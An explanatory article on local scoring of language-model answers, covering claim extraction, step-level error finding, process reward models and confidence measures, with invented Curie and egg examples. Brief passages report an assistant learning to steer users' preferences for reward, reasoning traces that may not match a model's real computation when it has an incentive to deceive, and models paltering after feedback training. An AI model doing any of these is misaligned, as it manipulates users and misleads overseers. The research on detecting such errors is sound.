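# Scoring the parts of a language model's answer: flagging unreliable segments and locating wrong reasoning steps

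## What it means to score part of an answer

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often produce answers that are right in some places and wrong in others. Local scoring methods give each part of an answer its own number, so that a person or another program can find the doubtful parts. The numbers can come from the model that wrote the answer or from a second model that judges it. Researchers use these methods on factual prose, where the parts are usually sentences or short statements, and on written reasoning, where the parts are steps.

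Suppose someone asks which elements Marie Curie discovered and which Nobel Prizes she won, and a model produces this (invented) answer:

> Marie Curie came from Warsaw. She discovered polonium, radium and thorium. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with her husband in 1915. She died in Paris.

A language model's answer about Marie Curie contains ten short statements, six true and four false. In fact, Jöns Jacob Berzelius discovered thorium decades before Curie's birth. Curie won the chemistry prize alone, in 1911, and she died at a sanatorium in the French Alps. A grader who has to give the whole answer one mark could fail it for containing errors or award it 60%. Neither mark helps a reader decide whether to trust the date 1903. An answer with four mistakes about Curie's childhood and none about her prizes would also earn 60%, but it would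 be much more useful to this reader.

Now a sum. A farm has 3 trays of 12 eggs, sells 10 eggs and packs the rest in boxes of six. How many boxes can it fill? A model writes:

1. There are 3 trays with 12 eggs each.
2. 3 × 12 = 38 eggs.
3. 38 − 10 = 28 eggs remain.
4. 28 ÷ 6 = 4 with 4 left over, so the farm fills 4 boxes.

Four boxes is the correct answer. Three twelves make 36, so 26 eggs remain, and 26 eggs also fill four boxes. A grader who checks only the last line gives full marks, and the error in step 2 goes unnoticed until someone asks how many eggs are left over.

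### Units, scores and flags

A *unit* is a piece of output with its own score. It can be a token (a word or fragment of a word), a span of words, a sentence, a paragraph, a claim or a reasoning step. A *claim* is a short statement taken from an answer that can be true or false on its own, such as "Curie discovered radium". A *reasoning step* is one numbered or separated part of a written chain of reasoning. The whole chain is a *trace*, and its earliest wrong step is the *first error* (step 2 in the egg sum). A unit's score is its *local score*. A *threshold* is a cut-off on that score, and a *flag* marks a unit whose score falls on the wrong side of it.

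The work has four stages: divide the answer into units, score them, choose which to flag, and act on the flags by warning a reader, looking something up or rewriting the unit. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, express scoring and flagging as a formula. A scoring function *c* takes a unit *s* and evidence *E* and returns a confidence between 0 and 1, and the unit is flagged if *c*(*s*; *E*) < τ for a threshold τ. The same rule works on reasoning. In one test, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error, and counts the solution as correct if there is no such step.

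Combining local scores into a single number loses the location of any error. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) rates a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each of its steps is correct. If the four egg steps scored 0.98, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, the product would be about 0.25. Four steps at 0.71 each give about the same product. The product is useful for picking the best of many solutions, which is its purpose in the paper, but anyone who wants to correct the calculation needs to know that the second step scored 0.30.

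### Truth, relevance and validity

A low score can mean different things, depending on which property is scored. *Factuality* is whether the unit is true, *relevance* is whether it helps to answer the question, and *validity* is whether a step follows from what came before. Researchers have not settled on names for these properties. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the existing terms into four groups and uses "coherence" for a step when everything it needs has already appeared in the trace. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same word for a step that follows logically from earlier ones, which is closer to validity.

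A false sentence can contradict its source or fail to follow from earlier steps. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example "Albert Einstein died in 1965". If the question came with a text that gives the year as 1955, the step contradicts its source. If earlier steps established only that Einstein was born in 1879 and lived to 76, the step is a bad inference, since 1879 plus 76 is 1955. A checker that compares sentences with documents would catch the first error but could miss the second. Systems that look up documents between reasoning steps can make both errors, so *PRO-Step* (2026) trains its scorer to judge each step's logic as well as its support in the retrieved text.

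Judging whether a claim is true also requires a reference. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks whether a chosen source, Wikipedia in this case, supports each claim, not whether the claim is true in an absolute sense. The overall score is the share of claims that are supported. This assumes that support is never debatable, that the source doesn't contradict itself and that every claim matters equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, restates these assumptions. Equal importance is the hardest to accept for the Curie answer, where the claim about Warsaw counts as much as a claim about a Nobel Prize.

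The Warsaw claim is true but doesn't help answer the question. Min and colleagues labeled such claims "Irrelevant". This made up about 15% of the labels for PerplexityAI, a search-based system that often copied search results whether or not they were relevant to the prompt. Irrelevant claims still count in the denominator, so they lower the score just as unsupported claims do, and a system that mostly strays off topic could get the same score as one that mostly invents things. PerplexityAI scored 71%. Leaving out its irrelevant claims would raise that to about 85%, based on the published label counts.

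A reasoning step can be correct but unnecessary, such as one that only restates the question. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) points out that scorers trained to detect errors often rate such steps well. Do and colleagues had mathematics teachers judge each step for relevance and coherence separately from correctness. Among solutions to school problems that contained at least one wrong step, 52% of those whose steps were all relevant and coherent still reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the others. The comparison includes only about fifty solutions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

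Step 3 of the egg sum is valid, but its result is false. It follows from step 2, since taking 10 from 38 leaves 28, but there were never 38 eggs. Researchers disagree about how to label such a step. In *ProcessBench*, a test of error-finding in mathematics, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask only for the first error, because the status of every later step is debatable. *Hard2Verify* (2025) counts any step that rests on an earlier error as incorrect, which would make steps 2, 3 and 4 all wrong. The first convention suits someone repairing the sum, who needs to find step 2. The second suits someone about to reuse the number 28, who also needs a warning on step 3.

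Wrong steps behind right answers are common enough to matter. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions whose final answers were correct, and found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems, 18.8% and 32.2% in two harder sets, and 51.8% in the hardest set, which had olympiad-level problems. The rate rose with difficulty for every model they tested. The solutions came from open models of 2024 and earlier, so the percentages are out of date for today's strongest systems.

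### Five measures, on ten claims

Suppose a scorer has given each of the ten Curie claims a score, where a higher score means more confidence that the claim is true, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Claim | True? | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered radium | yes | 0.95 | |
| Discovered polonium | yes | 0.90 | |
| Died in Paris | no | 0.85 | |
| Won the physics prize | yes | 0.80 | |
| Won the chemistry prize | yes | 0.70 | |
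| Came from Warsaw | yes | 0.45 | flag |
| Chemistry prize was in 1915 | no | 0.40 | flag |
| Physics prize was in 1903 | yes | 0.35 | flag |
| Discovered thorium | no | 0.30 | flag |
| Shared the chemistry prize with her husband | no | 0.20 | flag |

*Sensitivity* is the share of wrong units that receive a flag, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. The scorer missed the Paris claim. If the model also repeats that claim every time someone asks, it is a *confident error*, meaning a false claim that the model produces consistently and with high probability. *Specificity* is the share of right units that stay unflagged, 4 out of 6, or 67%. *Precision* is the share of flags that sit on wrong units, 3 out of 5, or 60%. Moving the threshold can improve one measure and worsen another. At 0.9 the scorer catches all four errors but also flags four true claims, so specificity drops to 33% and precision to 50%.

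*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes under-critical mistakes, where a *verifier* (any model that judges steps) passes a flawed solution, from over-critical ones, where it rejects a step in a sound solution. Scoring reasoning steps also allows another kind of error, in which the verifier correctly judges that a solution is flawed but marks the wrong step.

Precision depends heavily on how rare errors are. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, 4.5% of the claims by the model gpt-5-thinking were incorrect. On 1,000 claims with that error rate, the toy scorer, with its 75% sensitivity and 67% specificity, would flag about 34 of the 45 wrong claims and about 318 of the 955 right ones. Roughly one flag in ten would then mark a real error, compared with six in ten on the Curie answer.

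AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong unit ranks as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Four wrong and six right claims make 24 pairs, and the scorer orders 19 of them correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Four of the five pairs the scorer misorders involve the false claim about Paris, which it ranks as less doubtful than four true claims.

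*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the observed share of correct units. The five highest scores in the table average 0.84, and 80% of those claims are true; the five lowest average 0.34, and 40% are true. That is a fair match, though ten claims are far too few for a real test. A scorer can rank claims well even when its scores should not be read as probabilities. If every score were halved, the order would stay the same and AUROC would still be 0.79, but the top five would average 0.42 while 80% of them are true, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag the entire answer. A scorer can also match the overall share of true claims without ranking them at all. The ten original scores average 0.59, very close to the true share of 0.6, but a scorer that gave every claim 0.6 would match that share exactly and could not distinguish true claims from false ones.

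### Origins

Research on mathematics and on factual prose brought unit-by-unit grading into wide use. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared models trained on final answers alone with models trained on whole worked solutions. One example problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the right answer, 12. The rates of wrong final answers were similar, at 23.5% after answer-only training and 22.3% after training on worked solutions. Among solutions with right answers, 19.8% contained a wrong step after answer-only training, compared with 11.4% after training on worked solutions. However, human raters often disagreed about individual steps, and the ranges around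 those last two figures overlap. The group's best system, which added a model trained to score solutions, reduced the rate of wrong steps among solutions with right answers to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to harder problems the next year. They trained a *process reward model* (PRM), which scores each step of a trace, on 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. Choosing the solution the PRM rated highest gave the right answer to 78.2% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, a set of competition problems. This was a better result than choosing with a scorer trained only on final answers.

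Also in May 2023, Min and colleagues published a study that graded biographies claim by claim. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, and annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. The share of supported claims was 42% for InstructGPT, 58% for ChatGPT and 71% for PerplexityAI. They graded claims rather than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, as the Curie sentence about three elements does.

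Developers now count errors this way in their own reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives both the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one. The two measures can rank models differently. In the 2025 chart, OpenAI's o3 had a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher share of responses with a major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%).

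### Why overseers want the location

People who supervise AI systems increasingly have to judge work they couldn't easily do themselves. A verifier that points to one step gives them something small enough to check. Zheng and colleagues present error-finding as a contribution to *scalable oversight*, the effort to supervise systems that approach or exceed human abilities. Their own annotation shows how hard finding errors can be. The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise, but they hesitated so much over the harder problems that the team gave them reference solutions. Even then, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions being annotated, mostly because too few annotators agreed on where the error was.

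Uesato and colleagues add a safety reason. Wrong final answers are often easy to filter out, so the remaining errors are inside traces that end correctly, and an overseer most needs help with those. These errors matter more when the model is an agent, meaning that it uses tools to carry out tasks. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that one wrong intermediate step in an agent can do damage downstream even if the final answer is right.

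Step scores can also shape what a model learns. OpenAI argued in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) that rewarding each step trains a model to follow reasoning that people endorse, whereas rewarding only the result may reinforce a bad process that happens to work. It added that nobody yet knew how well its results would apply beyond mathematics. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction, which could learn to steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If evaluators rate each action separately, the assistant gets no reward for the later change in preferences. But they warn that a written trace need not match the computation inside the model, especially where the model might have an incentive to deceive. Even if an overseer finds every written step sound, the model may have reached its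 answer some other way.

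## Dividing an answer into units that can be scored

How a system divides an answer limits what a later flag can point to. This sentence from the Curie answer illustrates the options for dividing it: "She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with her husband in 1915."

| Unit | Example | What it makes possible | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | "husband" | A score for every word, straight from the model's own probabilities | A word alone is neither true nor false |
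| Entity (a name, date or number) | "Nobel Prize in Chemistry" | A quick check that a source mentions it | Its role in the sentence |
| Predicate and argument (an action and one participant, time or place) | When did she share the prize? In 1915 | A flag on a single relation | Natural wording, and time, since there are more units to check |
| Claim | "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" | A check against documents | Its links to other claims |
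| Sentence | The whole sentence | The original wording, with no extraction | The line between true and false parts |
| Paragraph | The whole answer | A judgment of order, emphasis and relevance | The place of the error |
| Reasoning step | "3 × 12 = 38 eggs" | A check on whether one move follows from earlier ones | Any detail inside the step |

Smaller units don't always locate an error better. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) discusses a news summary about a man with measles. The original article confirmed that he had measles, but an examination had failed to establish the cause of death. The summary said the examination had failed to establish how he got the illness. Annotators in an earlier project, who marked individual words, highlighted "how he got the illness". That phrase includes the correct information that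 he was ill, and the mistake is about what the examination was for. Annotators who mark words also tend to disagree. Their agreement in that project was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Checking entities misses errors in which a summary misuses a name from the article. In a second example from Cattan and colleagues, a summary says a paraglider fell in the Annalong Valley. The fall happened at Slieve Gullion, 30 miles away. A search for names missing from the article would not catch this error, because the article mentions the valley as the rescue team's training area.

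### One sentence from start to finish

Claim-based systems usually begin by prompting a language model to extract short claims. The model should extract five from the Curie sentence: she won the physics prize, she won it in 1903, she won the chemistry prize, she shared the chemistry prize with her husband, and she won the chemistry prize in 1915.

The next task is *decontextualisation*, which means rewriting each claim so that a checker can understand it without the rest of the answer. "She" becomes "Marie Curie", and "that was in 1915" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1915". That claim is false, but a careless rewrite such as "the chemistry prize was awarded in 1915" would pass, because Richard Willstätter won it that year. "Her husband" is harder to replace because the answer never names Pierre Curie. A model that fills in his name has to rely on its own knowledge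 and could add an error that the answer didn't contain.

The system then drops anything nobody could check. The prize sentence contains nothing like that, but if the model had added that Curie's story should inspire everyone, the system would have dropped that remark.

Finally, each claim has to be matched to the words in the answer that express it. The false date claim corresponds to three separate pieces of the sentence ("She", "Nobel Prize in Chemistry" and "in 1915"), and highlighting all of them would mark mostly correct words. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) deals with this by storing a core fact and its qualifiers separately. The chemistry half of the sentence would become the core fact (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Chemistry), with one qualifier for the date and another for the husband. The checker copies out the text it judges wrong, and a program flags the parts that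 contain that text. Here the core fact would pass and both qualifiers would fail, giving a score of one in three, whereas a system that kept all this as one claim would give it zero. The text matching can also flag a correct part if it contains the same string.

On 157 ChatGPT biographies, scoring qualifiers separately brought the results closer to human scores with all five models that Liu and colleagues tried. With the largest Qwen model, the average gap fell from 9.2 to 8.2 percentage points. They also compared TriQua, their method, with VeriScore, an earlier extractor that keeps each claim and its modifiers in one sentence. On longer answers about subjects such as business and virology, 98.5% of TriQua's facts followed from the original text, compared with 97.0% of VeriScore's, but VeriScore's claims made sense on their own more often (98.0% against 95.4%). Language models made these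 judgments, so the small differences are uncertain. But when the input was already a single short claim with evidence attached, checking it whole worked slightly better than any of the three ways of dividing it.

### Isolation against context

Splitting an answer into claims removes context that decontextualisation then restores, so each step can undo the other. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a faulty biography of Quentin Tarantino, who was born in 1963, with the sentence "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." Splitting gives three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential as a director. Only the second is false, so the error is easy to locate, but a checker can't tell who "he" is. If a model then adds context to each claim, the first becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s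 director". The model also adds the 1930s to the third claim, which makes all three false.

Adding context before splitting can raise the score by counting the same easy fact many times. If the model expands "he" to "Quentin Tarantino, an American filmmaker" in every sentence, the extractor produces "Tarantino is an American filmmaker" as a separate claim each time.

DnDScore keeps both versions of each claim. The checker receives the source document and the expanded claim as background, but verifies only the short claim. This can also limit the harm when the added context is wrong. In one case, the short claim was that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career, and a model expanded it with another wrestler's real name. The expanded claim failed because of the name, but DnDScore passed the short one.

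Wanner and colleagues tested the options on biographies written by 12 language models. On average, the checker accepted 36% of the short claims alone, 48% of the expanded claims and 52% of the short claims with the expanded ones as background. Adding the background turned 16.5% of all judgments from false to true and fewer than 0.5% from true to false. The checker probably rejected many of the short claims when it saw them alone because names were missing. But the experiment had no human labels, so the higher score could partly mean that a checker agrees more readily when it sees a fuller version of the same claim.

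### Question-answer pairs

Cattan and colleagues divide text more finely than claims do. A *predicate* is a word for an action, event or state, and its *arguments* supply who, what, when, where, why or how. Their method, QASemConsistency, expresses each link between a predicate and one argument as a question and an answer. In the measles summary, "died" produces two pairs:

- Who died? A man.
- How did someone die? From measles.

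The article supports the first pair but not the second. The claim "The man died of measles" would fail, and a reader wouldn't know whether the man or the cause was wrong. Cattan and colleagues list 12 pairs for this summary, of which the article supports seven. Dividing the summary into claims instead gives five, of which the article supports only one.

A trained parser writes the question-answer pairs. Human annotators first fail any pair whose answer the source doesn't mention, then judge whether the source supports the remaining pairs. Three crowdworkers checked each of 3,098 pairs from news summaries, biographies and the answers of AI search engines. For 27% of the predicates, the source supported some pairs but not others. Flagging everything attached to one of those predicates would flag correct material along with the error.

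Agreement between the annotators was much higher than for marking words, at 0.67 to 0.79 depending on the type of text. The new annotators also found errors that word-level annotators had missed. Of 74 news summaries, ten had passed the earlier annotation but contained at least one pair that the new annotators marked as unsupported. Seven of the ten had real errors, two were debatable, and one was the new annotators' mistake.

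The extra detail means more to check, with 6.3 pairs per sentence compared with 4.1 claims. The parser also makes mistakes. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and spurious pairs, was about 76 out of 100 for verbs and 72 for nouns that describe actions. Still, automatic checkers seem to work better with the pairs than with ordinary statements. When Cattan and colleagues converted the pairs into statements, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, fell by three to six points.

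### Medical answers

Biographies are easy to split because most of their sentences state a fact about one named person. Advice to patients is harder because it contains conditions, instructions and sympathy. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) tested extractors on 300 answers that doctors had written on a Reddit forum and a language model had rewritten in the style of a chatbot. One sentence told the patient that if the tests were rare or uncommon, "they" might recommend a specialist who knew the tests better. The FActScore extractor, which Min and colleagues designed for biographies, returned "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist." The answer never asserted the first two, and the third omits the condition. Other claims, such as "I spoke to your doctor", were impossible to check against medical literature.

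MedScore replaces the biographical examples in the prompt with medical ones, adds instructions for avoiding each type of faulty claim, and supplies the surrounding text. Two annotators checked the claims from three answers by hand and accepted 14 of FActScore's 75, 28 of MedScore's 39, and 9 of VeriScore's 10. VeriScore had the highest acceptance rate, but it produced the fewest claims and found none in 44 of the 300 answers.

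Three answers are too few for reliable percentages, but the choice of extractor also had a large effect on scores across the full set. When GPT-4o judged the claims from its own knowledge, the average score was 32% with FActScore's claims, 70% with MedScore's and 82% with VeriScore's (leaving out answers with no claims). A medical chatbot's factuality percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which extractor was used.

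### Cutting up reasoning

Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasoning step, as *TRACES* (2026) notes in a review of common methods. Some systems split the reasoning trace at the end of each sentence, and many split it at blank lines. Others have the model write special markers between steps, or ask a second model to divide the finished trace. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) groups a roughly fixed number of tokens into each step. This is enough for its goal of discouraging unnecessary length, but a step can end in the middle of a calculation.

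Splitting an answer at blank lines is convenient, but it often separates an explanation from its equation. *StepWiser* (2025) notes that neither piece then gives a judge enough to evaluate. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), an awkward cut may even lead a scorer to penalise sound reasoning. StepWiser trains the model to mark its own segments, each of which should be a complete move in the solution. This produces fewer steps, which take less work to label. When a second model divides the trace, it must not change the text. The prompt in *SCOPE-RL* (2026) forbids merging similar steps, removing hesitation or judging correctness, since a tidied trace may no longer contain the error.

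Longer steps can hide the faulty operation. Suppose the model had solved the egg sum in one step: "Three trays of 12, less 10, leaves 28 eggs, which fill 4 boxes." A verifier could reject this step, but its score wouldn't show that the multiplication was wrong.

Coarse labels can also leave out errors that the model later fixes. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, found this in DeltaBench, a test set that labels whole sections of a trace. They relabeled 13 of its traces sentence by sentence. Only 1,171 of the 2,030 sentences, or 58%, contained anything checkable. The others included announcements such as "Let us consider this approach" and comments such as "This seems reasonable".

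Skipping those sentences saves effort, but some of them matter. A plan can be bad without being false, and when Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users, one reported looking at the plan first. Expressions of doubt also matter. In a trace about baseball statistics, the model first gave figures with remarks such as "but I'm not sure", then restated them as facts without new evidence. A system that extracted only the figures would record the same claim twice and miss the change in confidence.

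Sentence-sized steps need context just as short claims do. In one trace about the age of the Hubble Space Telescope, the step "So we compute 2025-1992" depends on an earlier statement that the telescope launched in 1992 (it launched in 1990). Chen and colleagues therefore ask a model to list the earlier steps that each step relies on, and test whether the step follows from them. The subtraction passes this test, so a separate fact check is needed to catch the wrong launch date.

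### Lost, invented and corrected claims

On straightforward factual text, extractors can be very accurate. Two researchers on Bouchard's team checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. They found that one claim misrepresented the answer, 13 needed more context, and three other claims were missing. A smaller model that *MedRAGChecker* (2026) trained to extract biomedical claims did worse. Of 50 sets of claims, 12 split a fact into redundant pieces, eight merged separate facts into one, and three included an invented claim.

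Merging statements into one claim is risky because a checker may accept the whole claim after finding evidence for only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this pattern in its error analysis. Invented claims do less harm if the checker rejects them, as MedRAGChecker's did, but the resulting flag doesn't match any words in the answer.

An extractor can also correct an error before the claim reaches the checker. If an answer gives the wrong year for an event and the extractor writes down the right one, the claim passes and the error remains in the answer. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) tested this on biographies in which one year had been changed, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the extractor. When the prompt invited it to correct mistakes, 4.3% of its claims contradicted the text. With neutral prompts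 and several others that didn't ask for corrections, the rate was 0.2% to 0.5%, and a manual check found that many of those cases weren't real substitutions. At least for this model, the risk seems small unless the prompt encourages corrections.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a prompt with instructions to copy every claim exactly, however implausible, so that the extractor doesn't correct it. The prompt also requires each claim to be a standalone sentence. The extractor can't fully follow both instructions when the original sentence begins with "she", because a standalone sentence has to identify who "she" is.

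### True claims that mislead together

Even perfect claim extraction can miss a false impression that comes from the order of the claims or from what the answer leaves out. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing appears to have provoked the violence, although all three events happened.

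The MontageLie test contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, shuffled them to four degrees and wrote a new story in the shuffled order. FActScore, using GPT-4o mini as its checker, averaged an AUROC of 0.50 at distinguishing the original summaries from the altered ones, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o mini reached 0.64 when it judged each summary as a whole.

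The paper's own method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as their truth. Its order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. If the true order is violence, break-up, outing and the summary has outing, violence, break-up, two of the three pairs are wrong and the order score is 1/3. DoveScore multiplies this by the share of events that the source supports, then averages the result with the share of descriptive facts that the source supports, weighting each part by its number of facts. A summary containing only these three events would get 1/3, whereas counting true claims would give it 100%. However, DoveScore's average AUROC was only 0.65, and on the most lightly shuffled stories it did slightly worse than the best whole-text judge. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

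People fall for misleading combinations of true claims too. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), GPT-4o had to argue for conspiracy theories using only true claims, and its arguments were still largely effective at misleading participants. Misleading people with true claims is called *paltering*. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that paltering became more frequent and more harmful after models were trained on human feedback, even without any instruction to deceive.

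Omissions are especially hard to score locally because missing information isn't a unit that can be flagged. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested whether models could recognise news previews that misled readers by leaving something out. Even models with fairly high overall accuracy tended to call previews harmless and often missed the subtler cases. Models that reasoned at length caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

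## Scoring claims from the model's own behaviour

Once a system has divided an answer into claims, it can use the model that wrote the answer to give each claim a first score, without looking anything up. Researchers use four signals: the probabilities the model gave to its words, the confidence it states when asked, how often a claim reappears when the model answers the question again, and the model's internal activations while it writes. The signals differ in how much computation and what access to the model they require. All four reflect the model's certainty more than the truth, so false claims that the model makes consistently are hard to catch this way.

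### Token probabilities

A language model generates text by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Many services return the probability of each picked token, so scores based on these probabilities take little extra computation. The most familiar score is *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability, which is low when most tokens were predictable. A long answer with one wrong date can have low perplexity, because the date is only a few tokens among hundreds. Scoring by the least probable token avoids this dilution, but that token is often part of a rare surname or of a word split in an odd place.

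Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, use the least probable pair of neighbouring words. They average the token probabilities within each word to get a word confidence qₖ, average each word with the next, and keep the lowest result:

C = min over k of (qₖ + qₖ₊₁) / 2, with risk = −log C

Suppose the words at the end of the Curie prize sentence have these invented confidences: "with" 0.60, "her" 0.50, "husband" 0.40, "in" 0.95 and "1915" 0.35, which is the average of its two tokens, "19" at 0.65 and "15" at 0.05. The four pairs of adjacent words average 0.55, 0.45, 0.675 and 0.65, so the method picks out "her husband", with a risk of 0.80. The least probable token was "15", but averaging it with "19" and then with the confident word "in" hides it. Averaging removes a lot of the noise from unusual words, but it can hide an error that is only one word long.

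Qiao and colleagues tested the method on short questions with four open models and four datasets. The average AUROC was about 0.79, which was 0.15 to 0.18 higher than perplexity and about 0.04 higher than the least probable token. Longer texts were much harder. On RAGTruth, a set of 899 responses in which people had marked the errors, the AUROC was 0.59. Perplexity scored 0.47 and the least probable token 0.43, both worse than guessing. On FELM, a set of open-ended answers on five subjects, the method scored 0.60. These figures are for deciding whether a whole response contains an error, which is easier than finding the error.

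*Claim-conditioned probability* is designed to separate doubt about facts from doubt about wording. After "She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in", a model might split its probability between "1903" and "1911", which reflects doubt about the year. If the split is between "1903" and "December", the doubt is about wording, since both can lead to the same claim. The method picks out the tokens that carry the claim's meaning and uses the probabilities of their alternatives, without generating more text.

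Scores based on token probabilities have given weak results so far. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) compared several scores on claims from long answers by five open models. Claim-conditioned probability averaged an AUROC of 0.65 on biographies and 0.53 on a broader set of topics, close to plain perplexity (0.62 and 0.55). Agreement across samples averaged 0.85 and 0.73 with the same models. One likely reason for the gap is that each token's probability depends on everything before it, including mistakes. Once a model has wrongly written that an engineer was a racing driver, the name of a racing team becomes a probable continuation.

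### Stated confidence

The simplest signal is the model's own answer to "How sure are you?" A related method, P(True), prompts the model to say whether a claim is true and scores the claim by the probability the model gives to the word "True".

In *SeSE*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested stated confidence and P(True) on 7,407 claims by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, about a quarter of them false. Confidence that the models stated while answering had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58, depending on the model and dataset. Asking for it afterwards raised the AUROC to 0.64 to 0.68, and P(True) reached 0.72 to 0.79. Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor results for stated confidence to overconfidence.

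P(True) can do little better than chance with a smaller model. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with Qwen3-14B, which answered "True" for 93.8% of claims, and the AUROC was 0.53.

It is also hard to choose a level of stated confidence below which to flag an answer. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested thresholds meant to catch a target share of errors. With Llama-3-8B's stated confidence, the share caught differed from the target by 17 percentage points on average, even when the threshold was set using similar questions. For most of the other 18 methods in the study, the difference was under five points.

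### Agreement across samples

If a model knows a fact, it will probably repeat it when someone asks the same question again. If it made the fact up, the next answer will often contain something else. Sampling methods therefore generate several more answers to the original prompt, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and check each claim against them. Bouchard and colleagues write the basic score as

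c(s) = (1/m) Σ η(yⱼ, s)

where s is the claim, y₁ to yₘ are the m sampled answers, and η measures how far a sample *entails* the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the sample is. The value of η usually comes from a natural language inference model, a small classifier that takes two texts and gives the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

Take the false claim that Curie discovered thorium, and suppose ten new answers come out as follows (the numbers are invented).

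| What the sample contains | Samples | Probability of entailment | Probability of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorium in a list of her discoveries | 2 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Only polonium and radium | 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A statement that Berzelius discovered thorium | 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| No mention of any element | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The score is (2 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.05 + 0.01 + 2 × 0.02) / 10 = 0.22, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the claim. A simpler version, the *consistency score*, is the fraction of samples that support the claim, here two out of ten, or 0.2.

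The choice of η matters because most samples neither repeat a claim nor deny it. One alternative is the probability that the sample does *not* contradict the claim. This treats silence as agreement and gives the thorium claim 0.85, which would pass. Another leaves out the neutral probability and divides entailment by the sum of entailment and contradiction, which gives 0.47. Plain entailment did better than both in all ten combinations of model and dataset that Bouchard and colleagues tried. But it treats silence as disagreement, so a true detail that the model often leaves out gets a low score. The Warsaw claim in the Curie answer could score 0.45 because half the samples start with her research.

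### Three more complicated versions

*Matched-unit* scoring divides the samples as well as the original answer. It compares each unit with the closest unit in each sample and averages the results:

c(s) = (1/m) Σ max η(s′, s), taking the maximum over the units s′ of sample yⱼ

This avoids giving the inference model a long text to compare with a short one. But with about 25 claims per answer and ten samples, it needs around 10 × 25 × 25 = 6,250 comparisons, while the basic score needs 250. Because of the computation required, Bouchard and colleagues could use it only on sentences.

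*Question-based* scoring turns each claim into a question and has the model answer that question several times. *Semantic entropy*, the best-known score of this kind for long answers, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. Suppose the question is when Curie won the chemistry prize, and ten answers give 1911 seven times, 1915 twice and 1912 once. The entropy is 0.80 using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten agreed, and 2.30 if all ten were different.

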